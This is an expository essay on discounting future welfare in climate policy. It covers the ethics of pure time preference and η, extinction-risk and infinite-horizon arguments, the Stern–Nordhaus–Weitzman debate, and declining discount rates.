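Suppose an agency in 2026 can prevent either 100 deaths in 2076 or 150 deaths in 2126, at the same cost. At δ = 1 percent, it treats these as equivalent to about 61 and 55 present deaths, so it prevents the 100. An official in 2126 who followed the same rule would no longer discount either group, and would regret the choice. The agency could have predicted this regret from what it knew in 2026. Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan that one expects to try to reverse before it is complete. The regret is still awkward for anyone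 who thinks δ measures how much the deaths matter.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Even an impartial planner has to discount later welfare for the risk of extinction, much as an agent that might be shut down has to discount later rewards. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk h of dying out, weighting later welfare by the chance of survival is the same as discounting it at a rate of δ = h, as the economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1965.

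Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, set the extinction allowance at 0.1 percent a year. This implies that humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. Much higher values are hard to defend on these grounds. Someone who used extinction to justify a δ of 3 percent would have to believe that the chance of surviving the century was about 5 percent.

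The formula is the same, but the reason for discounting is different. Evidence can show that an extinction rate is wrong, and the right rate may rise or fall from one century to the next. The formula also treats the risk as given. If a policy reduces the risk, whether from pandemics, war or AI, it raises each later generation's chance of existing. A planner has to count that benefit separately.

### Futures without an end

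Adding up welfare without discounting is difficult if the future has no end. Two futures can both have infinite total welfare even if everyone is better off in one of them. Engineers avoid a similar problem by setting the discount factor γ below 1.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that the difficulty extends beyond simple addition. He considered rankings of endless streams of welfare that are continuous, so that tiny changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and that place a stream higher if some generation gains and none loses. He found that any complete ranking like this must sometimes favour earlier welfare over later welfare.

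Kenneth Arrow found this persuasive and gave an example. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation, forever. Without discounting, the endless benefits outweigh any finite cost, so the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left to live on.

Dasgupta replies that Koopmans's conditions require δ to be positive but do not determine how large it must be. A δ of one-billionth of a percent would satisfy them. The theorem therefore does not support the values of 1, 2 or 3 percent that economists have often used.

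*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) begins with a thought experiment by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which a planner chooses a policy as if they had an equal chance of becoming anyone it affects. This works for a fixed, finite population but not for an infinite one, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. They add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero.

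The three economists therefore give everyone the same chance on the condition that their generation comes to exist. If a future generation has a 90 percent chance of existing, each of its members gets 90 percent of the weight of someone alive today. The planner then adds up, over all generations:

chance that the generation exists × number of people in it × their average welfare

Chichilnisky and colleagues show that this sum is well defined under two conditions:

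- The expected number of people who will ever live, allowing for extinction, is finite.
- Each person's welfare lies between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit.

If nobody's welfare can be further than some amount M from zero, the expected total cannot be further from zero than M times the expected number of people.

The first condition depends on how population growth compares with the risk of extinction. Suppose 130 million people are born each year and the yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent. The expected number of future births is then 130 billion. If births instead grew by 0.2 percent a year forever, the expected number would be infinite, because births would grow faster than the chance of survival fell.

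The condition can also fail if the world becomes safer. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, humanity would have about an 87 percent chance of never going extinct, and the expected number of people would again be infinite. Physical limits such as the death of the Sun may rule this out. The solution therefore depends partly on a claim about the physical world, and someone who expects humanity to last forever would need another way to rank infinite futures.

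In earlier work, Chichilnisky raised a separate concern that she called "dictatorship of the present". If a planner who uses a discounted sum prefers one policy to another, there is always some date after which nothing that happens to later generations could change that preference. Extinction discounting has this feature too, and the three economists discuss a refinement that also gives some weight to the very long run.

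### The excessive-saving objection

Many economists are less troubled by infinity than by how much an impartial planner would ask people to save. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a society's wealth, including its machines, skills and natural resources, earns a constant return r. This return is its only income, and there is no other source of growth. The optimal saving rate follows in three steps:

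1. When saving is optimal, r = δ + ηg. Consumption should therefore grow at g = (r − δ)/η.
2. On the best path, wealth K grows at the same rate as consumption, so the society must save gK each year.
3. Its income is rK, so the share of income it saves is s = gK/rK = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With r at 4 percent, δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, the society should save 97.5 percent of its income. If income is $50,000 per person, each person would consume $1,250 and invest the rest. Consumption would then grow by 3.9 percent a year and take about 95 years to reach the $50,000 they could have consumed from the start by saving nothing. Dasgupta calls a saving rate this high absurd.

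Arrow used the same kind of calculation to argue for a positive δ. He found that under plausible assumptions, counting all generations' welfare equally would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. In the simple model, δ = 0 and η = 1.5 give exactly two-thirds. Arrow thought equal treatment was reasonable in itself, but he had a very strong intuition that no generation should have to save so much.

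The objection is particularly forceful because the people who benefit would be richer than the people who sacrifice. Greaves compares it with the complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding because the rich would have to give most of their money to the poor. That sacrifice would at least help people who have less, whereas in the saving model people today would live in poverty to enrich descendants who would be well off anyway.

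Dasgupta responds by raising η and leaving δ near zero. At η = 2 the optimal saving rate falls to about 49 percent, and at η = 3 to about 32 percent. A planner could instead keep η at 1 and raise δ to 2 percent, which gives a saving rate of 50 percent.

These two solutions give opposite results if people expect to become poorer. Suppose consumption will fall by 1 percent a year. With δ at zero and η at 2, the discount rate is −2 percent, so the planner does more for later people because they will have less. With δ at 2 percent and η at 1, the rate is +1 percent, so the planner does less for them even though they will be poorer. If the reason for limiting saving is that it is unfair to burden a poorer generation for the sake of a richer one, only η represents that reason.

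Parfit argued instead that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up for others, a planner can adopt that limit directly rather than discount the future. Suppose a government could spend the same amount to prevent either a minor disaster soon or a major disaster later. A discount rate could lead it to prevent the minor one, but concern about excessive sacrifice gives no reason to prefer that choice, because both require the same sacrifice.

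Stern complained that the 97 percent figure came from a very artificial economy. Dasgupta agreed but replied that in large climate models it is hard to tell which assumption produces a result. More realistic assumptions do lower the figure. If technology improves without extra saving, later generations will be richer anyway, and people today need to save less for them. If returns fall as wealth builds up, each additional dollar saved does less good. The 97 percent figure is therefore strong evidence against combining a δ near zero with an η of 1 in this model, but much weaker evidence against a δ near zero by itself.

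### Partiality to people near us

Most people think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers. Arrow and others have defended a positive δ as the same kind of permitted partiality, favoring nearer generations over more distant ones.

Critics including Cowen and Parfit reply that this confuses the value of an outcome with what people must do about it. A stranger's child matters as much as one's own, even if nobody has to treat the two children equally. Similarly, someone can accept that welfare in 2126 is as valuable as welfare today and still deny that people must always maximize welfare.

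A defender of δ can answer that an economist's welfare function can rank policies by how advisable they are, with permitted partiality already included, and need not measure value from an impartial point of view. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, lends some support to this kind of answer. He argues that economists need not accept the methodological commitment that the standard philosophical account of pure time preference attributes to them, and that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances. But he also sets out an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against the way much of welfare economics now uses pure time preference.

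Even if partiality is permissible, it may not justify a constant yearly discount rate. In the version Dasgupta attributes to Arrow, each generation gives extra weight to its own welfare and weights all later generations equally. The weight then falls only once, after the present generation, so people in 2126 count the same as people in 2226. Dasgupta objects that such partiality belongs in private life, and that public officials should not let personal interests affect their judgment.

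Another version, which Mogensen (2019) calls "discounting for kinship" in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, gives later generations less weight as the bonds of kinship weaken. If concern halves with each generation of 30 years, δ is about 2.3 percent a year. Parfit accepted that people might give their children's welfare more weight than their grandchildren's, but doubted that effects on the fifth generation should concern them more than effects on the sixth. He also thought that kinship makes no difference when a policy would inflict severe harm. Mogensen argued in a talk that Parfit had not shown kinship discounting to be misguided, and in the paper he defends the idea and sets out its limits.

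Parfit's point about severe harm seems important for public policy. A parent may buy a gift for a child instead of giving the money to charity, but may not poison a neighbour's well to save the child money. Policies that damage later generations can be more like poisoning the well than buying the gift, and partiality gives little reason to discount those harms.

### Impatience or social distance

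Cowen (2019), in *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations*, thinks there is a case for a planner to respect many people's impatience about their own lives, even if δ between generations is zero. Someone might want a favourite basketball team to win sooner rather than later. The preference may be arbitrary, but so is caring about the team, and a theory that values satisfying people's preferences should count it. A trade-off between generations involves different people, so no single person's preference would settle it.

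Using different rates within and between lives creates a problem, though, because generations overlap. Suppose a planner gives every generation equal weight but discounts each person's later years at 2 percent, as that person does. At any given date, a 70-year-old's welfare would count about 37 percent as much as a 20-year-old's. In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, Cowen argues that the two rates must be equal to avoid strongly counterintuitive results, and that both could plausibly be zero.

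In *Social bias, not time bias*, Greene (2024) argues that the debate has focused on the wrong attitude. People are impatient mainly about their own pleasures and pains. In experiments, their impatience shrinks or disappears when they choose the timing of someone else's experiences, and shrinks when they choose the timing of events that nobody experiences.

Greene also links impatience to the experience of waiting. Suppose someone can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but will be unconscious for those ten hours, so the wait will feel like seconds. The single cookie then loses most of its appeal, even though the delay is just as long. Nobody experiences a wait for events after their own death, so impatience is a poor explanation for why people care less about the distant future.

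Greene's alternative explanation is social bias, meaning that people care less about others who seem more socially distant. Researchers can measure this by asking people to list those closest to them and then choose between money for themselves and money for people at different places on the list.

This affects both approaches to discounting. For descriptivists, it strengthens the objection from Heal and colleagues that impatience about one's own future is a poor guide to δ between generations. Measurements of impatience also vary widely, with one major review finding yearly discount rates from −6 percent to infinity. For prescriptivists, Greene argues that social closeness is a better reason than time for discounting the welfare of future people, because time alone is morally arbitrary.

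But social distance does not increase by a fixed percentage each year. For someone in Oslo, a stranger living in Lima today may be no closer than a stranger born in Oslo in 2150. A government that discounted for social distance would therefore have to give less weight to many people alive now, and would need to defend that openly. Greene's argument makes δ look more like a rough substitute for favouritism than a basic feature of people's values.

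### Choosing η

A planner who sets δ to zero still has to choose η, which is partly a moral judgment about inequality. One way to choose it is to consider transfers between people, as in a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun that Greaves describes. Money moves from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, so some is lost on the way. If one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000, a transfer might take £40,000 from the first but deliver only £10,000 to the second. Someone who thinks this makes things neither better nor worse overall is using an η of about 1.2.

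Dasgupta considers two people who consume $360 and $36,000 a year, and asks what cut to the richer person's consumption would be as bad as a 1 percent cut for the poorer one. The table shows the answers, the saving rates from the simple model, and the discount rates if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. δ is 0.1 percent throughout.

| η | Cut for the richer person as bad as a 1% cut for the poorer | Optimal saving rate when r = 4% | Discount rate when growth is 2% |
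|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 97.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 32.5% | 6.1% |

Dasgupta favours an η between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher. With 2 percent growth, an η of 3 gives a discount rate above 6 percent, as high as many estimates of the market return, even though δ is almost zero. In this table, raising η from 1 to 3 adds four percentage points to the discount rate, as much as raising δ from 0.1 to 4.1 percent would.

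The argument from greater wealth has limits. Cowen points out that the usual adjustment is accurate only for very small changes in a person's wealth, while many policies that affect future generations involve large changes. Some people can also remain poor while average consumption grows. If a flood in 2100 mainly hurts people who are poorer than today's taxpayers, a higher η strengthens the case for preventing it, even though it would weaken that case in a formula based on average consumption.

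A high η also has uncomfortable implications for the present. Dasgupta estimates that people in rich countries consume about twenty times as much as people in poor ones. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 400 times as much to the poorer person. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that rich countries give very little foreign aid, which fits badly with their professed concern for future victims of climate change, many of whom will be richer than today's poor. Dasgupta replies that rich countries have a special responsibility for harm caused by their emissions, whereas poverty today has many causes and bad government can make it hard for outsiders to help. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on who caused the harm, which η cannot represent.

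Evidence about behaviour does not settle the value of η. Greaves reports studies of insurance choices that imply a value between 2 and 4. Stern calculated 1.97 from British income tax in 1973–74, assuming that the government wanted every taxpayer to make an equal sacrifice. The same method gives 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. The fall may reflect a change of government more than any change in how much money benefits people.

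Dasgupta criticises Stern and the economist William Cline for taking η from consumer behaviour while relying on moral philosophers for δ, a combination he calls "neither good economics nor good philosophy". His criticism of the justification seems right, since a planner who rejects people's impatience as a guide to δ needs to explain why people's other choices should determine η. An analyst could explain this, for example, by using behaviour only to learn how quickly the benefits of extra consumption shrink, but would then need a separate moral argument for how much weight to give inequality.

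## What Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

Stern's review for the British government, published in October 2006, recommended starting deep cuts in emissions almost at once, at a cost of about 1 percent of world output a year. Stern estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing 5 to 20 percent of consumption every year. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured a "climate-policy ramp", with small cuts at first and larger ones later. In Dasgupta's account, Nordhaus thought it fairer and more efficient to invest first in machines and skills, especially in poor countries.

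By the end of the year Nordhaus had concluded that Stern's case depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate. But only δ, the rate of pure time preference, was near zero. Stern's discount rate for goods was higher, and one of his complaints about the debate was that people confused the two.

### The two sets of values

Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the possibility of extinction, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. In the model he used to answer Stern, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, values chosen to fit market returns. With growth of 2 percent, the rule gives 5.5 percent.

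Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, reviewed Stern's work in the same journal issue as Nordhaus. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he offered a "trio of twos" as his guess at what most economists would consider reasonable.

| | δ | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
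| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,500 |

Stern gives a benefit a century away about 60 times as much weight as Nordhaus does. Some accounts put the factor at 100 because they use a discount rate of 6 percent for Nordhaus, as Kelleher does. *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Peres 2024) gives 5.4 percent. Growth varies over time in both men's models, so any single rate is a simplification. The median rate in a later survey of experts fell between Stern's and Nordhaus's.

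Weitzman used a simple trade to show how much depends on these numbers. Suppose the world can give up 1 percent of its output now to avoid losing 5 percent of its output in a century. The output at stake grows at rate g, while the discount rate is δ + ηg, so each dollar of cost brings a benefit of

5 × e^(−(δ + (η − 1)g) × 100)

Stern sets η to 1, which makes growth drop out of the formula, so his values give about $4.50 in benefits for each dollar spent, whatever the growth forecast. The trio of twos gives 9 cents, and Nordhaus's values give 15 cents.

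### Nordhaus's model with Stern's discounting

In a test published in 2007, Nordhaus ran DICE, his model of the world economy and climate, with three sets of discounting assumptions and compared the optimal carbon prices it calculated for 2015. His prices are per tonne of carbon, which produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they look high beside modern prices, which are usually per tonne of carbon dioxide.

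With Nordhaus's own values, the best price was $35 per tonne of carbon, or about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With Stern's δ and η, it rose to $360 per tonne of carbon, or about $98 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the third run, Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1 percent but raised η to 3 so that the model again matched market returns, and the price fell back to roughly its original level.

In DICE, therefore, producing the high price took both a near-zero δ and a low η. The test left Nordhaus's assumptions about climate damage unchanged, so it shows that discounting alone can move his answer a long way towards Stern's. It does not show that discounting is the only possible reason for deep cuts.

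Dasgupta notes that William Cline had recommended aggressive emissions cuts in 1992, using values of δ and η close to Stern's but much older climate science. Dasgupta concludes that Stern's recommendations came more from these two ethical parameters than from new facts about the climate.

Discounting still has a large effect on official carbon prices. The US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon was $42 per tonne of carbon dioxide under President Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes much of this variation to differences in discount rates.

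### A small loss that begins in 2200

Nordhaus also asked how much people should pay today, in a single year, to remove a hypothetical "wrinkle" in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1 percent forever, starting in 2200.

On Stern's values, the answer is 56 percent of a year's world consumption. Average consumption would fall from $10,000 to $4,400 for that year, so that people two centuries later could have $130,000 each instead of $129,870. The calculation has three steps:

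1. When η is 1, losing 0.1 percent of consumption costs the same welfare however rich people are. Call this 0.001 units a year.
2. At a δ of 0.1 percent, an endless loss of 0.001 units a year starting now adds up to 1 unit. A delay of 200 years reduces this to e^−0.2, or 0.82 units.
3. A one-year sacrifice that costs 0.82 units leaves people with e^−0.82, or 44 percent, of their usual consumption.

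On Nordhaus's values, the same method gives a payment of about 26 cents per person.

A defender of Stern can point out that the loss is small each year but lasts a very long time. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, humanity will survive another thousand years on average. Even so, few people would accept that a generation should give up more than half its consumption for a year to help descendants who will be thirteen times richer.

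The example is as much an argument against an η of 1 as against a low δ, though it is usually taken as an argument against the low δ. With Stern's growth rate, the payment falls from $5,600 per person to about $43 if η rises to 2 and δ stays at 0.1 percent, or to about $33 if δ rises to 1.5 percent and η stays at 1. Either change removes the strange result, so we can't tell from the example which value is wrong.

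Stern accepted part of this criticism, but not a higher δ. In *The Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2008) calculated that more than 90 percent of the estimated welfare loss from climate change came after 2200 under his original values. The share fell to about 30 percent at η = 1.5 and about 10 percent at η = 2. He had some sympathy with those who saw the 90 percent figure as a reason to raise η, though he thought many people would find η = 2 very egalitarian when applied to rich and poor people alive today.

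### Stern's reply

Besides the familiar objections to market rates, Stern argued that Nordhaus and Weitzman were misapplying discount rates. A discount rate gives the value of a small change along a particular growth path, but climate policy helps determine which path the world follows. With δ at zero and η at 2, the rate is 4 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but zero if warming stops growth. An analyst who uses the 4 percent rate to reject climate action therefore assumes that growth will continue without it.

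This is a good objection to taking a fixed rate from the market. It is weaker against DICE, which recalculates the discount rate as growth changes. Growth stays strong in DICE largely because Nordhaus assumes fairly modest damage, so the disagreement here is about damage rather than discounting.

Stern also argued against investing now at 6 percent and paying for environmental repairs later, because the price of those repairs will probably rise. Over fifty years, $100 invested at 6 percent grows to about $2,000. If the cost of protecting a coastline or a forest meanwhile rises by 4 percent a year, that money will buy less than three times as much protection as $100 buys now. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, cannot be reversed at any price.

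Stern responded to the objection that a near-zero δ implies excessive saving by citing a model he had built with the economist James Mirrlees, in which technology improves by 3 percent a year. With δ at zero and η at 2, the best saving rate in the model is between 19 and 29 percent, compared with 50 percent if technology does not improve. This supports a near-zero δ, but Stern's review used an η of 1, not 2.

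Stern's most important reply concerned risk. His team had run its climate model many times with different assumptions about warming and damage, and averaged the results. When the team replaced each uncertain quantity with its most likely value, the estimated loss fell from 10–11 percent of consumption to 3–4 percent. Stern concluded that Dasgupta and Nordhaus were wrong to attribute his results to ethics alone.

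The table shows the estimated average loss from unchecked warming, as a percentage of consumption, for different values of η and different assumptions about how steeply damage rises with temperature. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage if damage rises with the square of warming, and multiplies it by eight if damage rises with the cube.

| How damage rises with warming | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
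|---|---|---|---|
| Square (power of 2) | 10.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Power of 2.5 | 16.5% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Cube (power of 3) | 33.3% | 29.3% | 29.1% |

In the top row, doubling η cuts the estimated loss by about two-thirds, roughly as much as ignoring risk does. Both sides were therefore right about what drove the headline figure. In the bottom row, η makes little difference because it also measures dislike of risk. A higher η gives less weight to people who will be rich but more weight to futures in which warming has made people poor, and the two effects nearly cancel.

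Stern estimated that holding greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would prevent about 90 percent of the damage for about 1 percent of world output. The policy is therefore worthwhile in his model even at the lowest figure in the table. He added that it would probably still be worthwhile with a δ of 1 percent.

Some critics disputed the damage estimates. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused Stern of counting risk twice and of assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. They called this substandard analysis, but considered the low discount rate only debatable. Stern later came to believe that his review had underestimated the damage.

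Stern also said that his main argument did not depend on the model. He put the chance of more than 5°C of warming at 47 percent if greenhouse gases stabilised at 750 parts per million, and at 7 percent if they stabilised at 550. He thought it was reasonable to pay 1 percent of output for that reduction in risk, and he derived a carbon price of about $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide from the cost of meeting the target. This method does not require adding up discounted damages, but anyone who chooses a target still has to decide how much present people should pay to protect later ones.

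### Weitzman's insurance argument

Weitzman sided with Nordhaus on δ and η. He called Stern's values extreme and suggested that an uncharitable reader might suspect Stern of choosing them to justify a conclusion he had already reached. But he thought the conclusion might be right, for reasons that Stern's formal analysis did not capture.

One reason was the climate beta. Standard models make climate damage proportional to output, which implies a beta of 1 and a discount rate close to the return on shares. Weitzman saw no deep economic reason to assume this proportionality. Warming mainly harms farming, coasts and natural habitats, while growth over the next century will depend largely on technology.

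Weitzman tried a beta of 0.5, with a return of 7 percent on shares and 1 percent on safe assets. This discounts half of each future dollar at 7 percent and the other half at 1 percent. For a dollar a century away, the half discounted at 1 percent is worth about 18 cents today, and the other half is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Together they imply a rate of 1.7 percent, close to Stern's. He used 0.5 to show how easily market data could support a low rate, without defending it as the correct value.

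His larger argument treats climate policy as insurance against catastrophe:

1. In standard models the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. Nobody has experience of a world more than 6°C warmer. Weitzman put the chance of reaching one within a century at about 3 percent, but stressed that such estimates are very uncertain.
3. Someone who has to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data should give extreme outcomes more probability than an ordinary bell curve does. Statisticians call this a thick tail.
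4. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is its value in each possible future, multiplied by the probability of that future and added up. In Weitzman's example, the thick tail makes this sum infinite.

If a future benefit is infinite, the choice of discount rate hardly matters. Stern's rate multiplies a benefit a century away by about 1/4 and Nordhaus's by about 1/245, but an infinite benefit remains infinite at either rate.

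However, an infinite answer is a poor guide to how much to spend. Taken literally, it would justify giving up almost everything to reduce one danger slightly. Other dangers may also have thick tails, a possibility Weitzman raised for nuclear power, burying carbon dioxide and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool it). The result is better read as a warning that the worst outcomes may matter more than the discount rate.

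Weitzman's advice was more gradual than Stern's. He recommended raising carbon prices steadily, spending more on detecting disasters early, and waiting ten or twenty years before reconsidering drastic cuts. This plan works only if the warning comes in time, and Stern doubted it would. Stern found the argument about thick tails persuasive, but he preferred to model risks directly instead of including them in a discount rate.

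### One discount rate for welfare and another for compensation

Stern and Nordhaus both wrote as though there were one correct discount rate for climate policy. Goulder and Williams (2012) argue in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* that there are two, because economists ask two different questions about a policy.

One question is whether the policy would increase social welfare, as measured by some chosen formula. This requires a "social-welfare-equivalent" rate, which depends on ethical judgments about δ and η. The other is whether the policy would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers. This requires a "finance-equivalent" rate, which is the market interest rate, because compensation paid across time would have to earn or pay interest.

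Suppose a project costs $20 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in a century. At Stern's 1.4 percent, the benefit is worth $247 today, so the project increases welfare by his formula. At 5.5 percent, a $20 loan would grow to about $4,900, far more than future people would gain, so the project fails the compensation test. The two results are consistent because the formula and the test measure different things.

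*A Primer on Discounting, Climate Change, and Intergenerational Equity* (Bakija, 2015) makes a similar distinction between a market rate for questions of efficiency and a social rate for questions of equity. This distinction explains how two competent economists could use very different rates without either making a mistake. A government would still have to choose which of the two questions to base its policy on.

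### Kelleher's five approaches

Kelleher extends the diagnosis by distinguishing three kinds of descriptivism and two kinds of prescriptivism. The table groups them by the purpose of each calculation.

| Approach | What the calculation is for | Source of the rate | Kelleher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity-cost descriptivism | Finding out whether the money would earn more elsewhere | Returns on investment | Rejects it |
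| Goulder-Williams descriptivism | Finding policies whose winners could compensate the losers | Market interest rates | Rejects it |
| Revealed-ranking descriptivism | Ranking futures by the present generation's preferences | Saving and borrowing | Compatible with both kinds of prescriptivism |
| Prescriptivism about value | Ranking futures by how much good they contain | Ethical argument about value | Compatible with the other kind and with revealed ranking |
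| Prescriptivism about all moral considerations | Ranking futures by value, justice and anything else that matters morally | Wider ethical argument | Compatible with the value-only kind and with revealed ranking |

Kelleher rejects opportunity-cost descriptivism because private returns leave out side effects such as pollution. He prefers to treat the consumption that an alternative investment would have produced as a cost of the climate project, counted at the date when people would have enjoyed it. The analyst still needs a separate rate to compare consumption at different dates.

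He objects to the compensation test behind Goulder-Williams descriptivism. The usual method of adding up what people would pay or accept does not reliably show that winners could compensate losers, and after a change passes the test, reversing it can pass too.

Kelleher nevertheless suspects that Nordhaus was using this approach. In his review of Stern, Nordhaus imagined a government that makes the emissions cuts his model recommends and borrows enough to compensate people for the cost. Everyone born more than fifty years later would be better off even after repaying the debt. Nordhaus wrote that his policies "by construction must be Pareto-improving", and noted that Stern's were not.

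Kelleher also cites evidence from an analysis by David von Below and two colleagues. They found that the consumption path Nordhaus's model ranks highest gives early generations more than they would have without a climate policy, and gives later ones less until at least the twenty-third century. Nordhaus recommended the model's emissions cuts but not that transfer from later generations to earlier ones. This makes sense if he was using the model to find efficient cuts and not to decide how much each generation should have. Kelleher presents this as an interpretation, since Nordhaus also used the opportunity-cost argument.

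The two prescriptive approaches differ over whether to include justice in the calculation. A rich country that compensates a poor one for damage from its emissions may be giving the poor country what it is owed, which is different from promoting value by sending money only because it will do more good there. Kelleher thinks Stern was ranking futures by value alone, while Dasgupta wanted to include every moral consideration. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from using the same formula for different purposes.

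Revealed-ranking descriptivism fits Weitzman's complaint that Stern had imposed his own preferences on everyone else. Kelleher thinks its defenders should label their results as descriptions of what the present generation wants, and should not claim that people's saving can settle what is owed to later generations.

The last three approaches answer different questions, so one person could consistently use three different discount rates. But if the three results conflict, a government deciding whether to build the sea wall needs a reason to follow one of them, and a better description of each calculation will not provide that reason.

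### Facts, ethics and purpose

According to Peres, Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about normative assumptions and the purpose of the analysis, not about facts. This is right about δ but too strong for the dispute as a whole.

The gap between the two discount rates is 4.1 percentage points, and δ accounts for only 1.4 of them. The other 2.7 come from ηg, which is 1.3 percent for Stern and 4 percent for Nordhaus. How those 2.7 points divide between the growth forecast and η depends on which is changed first, with growth accounting for 0.7 to 1.4 points and η for 1.3 to 2. Over a century, the difference in δ changes the weight on a benefit by a factor of about 4, and the difference in ηg changes it by about 15.

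The growth forecast is a factual question, as are the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from each degree of warming and the chance of extreme warming. These can matter as much as discounting. In *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, Dietz and Stern (2014) later argued that Nordhaus's own framework supports deep cuts in emissions once it allows for effects on growth, steeply rising damage and climate risk.

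The disagreement about δ was ethical, as was much of the disagreement about η. Better measurements of saving or interest rates could not have resolved these ethical disagreements, because Stern and Nordhaus differed on whether market behaviour should determine what people today do for future generations.

Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about purpose was over whether to look for emissions cuts that need no sacrifice or to ask how much present people should sacrifice. If Nordhaus was only looking for cuts that need no sacrifice, his discount rate does not conflict with Stern's. However, he also wrote that Stern's conclusions about the need for "extreme immediate action" would not survive market-based discounting. That is a claim about what governments should do, and the compensation test alone cannot support it. Both men could accept a carbon price of $35 per tonne of carbon in 2015, since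 on Nordhaus's figures it would pay for itself. They still disagreed about whether present people should bear the cost of going further.

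## How to combine rates when people disagree or the future is uncertain

A government that cannot decide between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's could average the two rates, or it could calculate what a future benefit is worth today at each rate and average those present values. Averaging the present values gives much more weight to the distant future than averaging the rates.

### Averaging discount factors instead of rates

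Suppose an analyst thinks the discount rate for the next few centuries is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent makes $1,000 in 100 years worth about $18 today. Averaging the present values at the two rates instead, as in Weitzman's climate beta example, gives $184, which is ten times as much and equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7 percent.

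| Years until the $1,000 arrives | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | less than 1 cent | $68 | 1.35% |

The equivalent rate falls because the 7 percent case contributes less and less to the average. After a century it supplies only a quarter of 1 percent of the total, so the average is roughly half the value at 1 percent. Halving a value once makes little difference to a yearly rate when it is spread over centuries. At long horizons, the equivalent rate is approximately

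lowest possible rate + ln(1/p)/t

where p is the probability of the lowest rate and t is the number of years. With p at one half and t at 200, this gives 1 percent plus 0.35 percentage points. Economists call a schedule like this a declining discount rate.

The equivalent rate declines only if a low rate tends to last. If the rate were instead set at random to 1 or 7 percent each year, low and high years would largely cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay at about 3.96 percent at every horizon. The $1,000 in 100 years would then be worth $19 instead of $184.

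### What Arrow's panel recommended

In September 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency asked twelve economists how it should discount the costs and benefits of projects that affect future generations. The panel included Arrow, Nordhaus, Weitzman and Geoffrey Heal, who disagreed about much else. Maureen Cropper of the University of Maryland chaired the workshop and helped write up the advice, which the group published in 2013 and 2014. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) called the arguments for a declining rate compelling and urged American regulators to seriously consider using one.

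They reached this conclusion by two routes. One starts from the Ramsey rule and treats growth as uncertain. If growth varies randomly around a known average, with no link between one year and the next, the rule gains a third term:

social discount rate = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The new term lowers the rate because a planner who fears bad outcomes sets more aside for them. Its effect is small for the United States. With δ at zero, η at 2, average growth of 1.8 percent and a σ of 3.6 percent, it reduces the rate from 3.6 to 3.34 percent. Rare catastrophes could matter more. The panel cites an estimate that the risk of events such as a depression or a deadly pandemic could lower the rate by another 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

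Unlike those two adjustments, persistence in good or bad growth makes the discount rate fall with the horizon, as does uncertainty about average long-run growth. In an example by the economist Christian Gollier, a member of the panel, average growth is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent. With δ at zero and η at 2, the discount rate starts at 3.8 percent and falls to 2 percent after three hundred years.

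The other method averages present values over possible interest rates, as in the table above, and uses historical bond yields to estimate how long high or low rates last. Three studies of two centuries of American data all produced discount rates that decline with the time horizon. Using these instead of a constant 4 percent rate raised one estimate of the social cost of carbon from $10.70 per ton of carbon to between $19.50 and $27.

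France and the United Kingdom already had declining schedules. France's discounted at 4 percent a year for the first thirty years and 2 percent after that. The present value of a $1 million benefit a century away was about $74,000, compared with $18,000 at a constant 4 percent.

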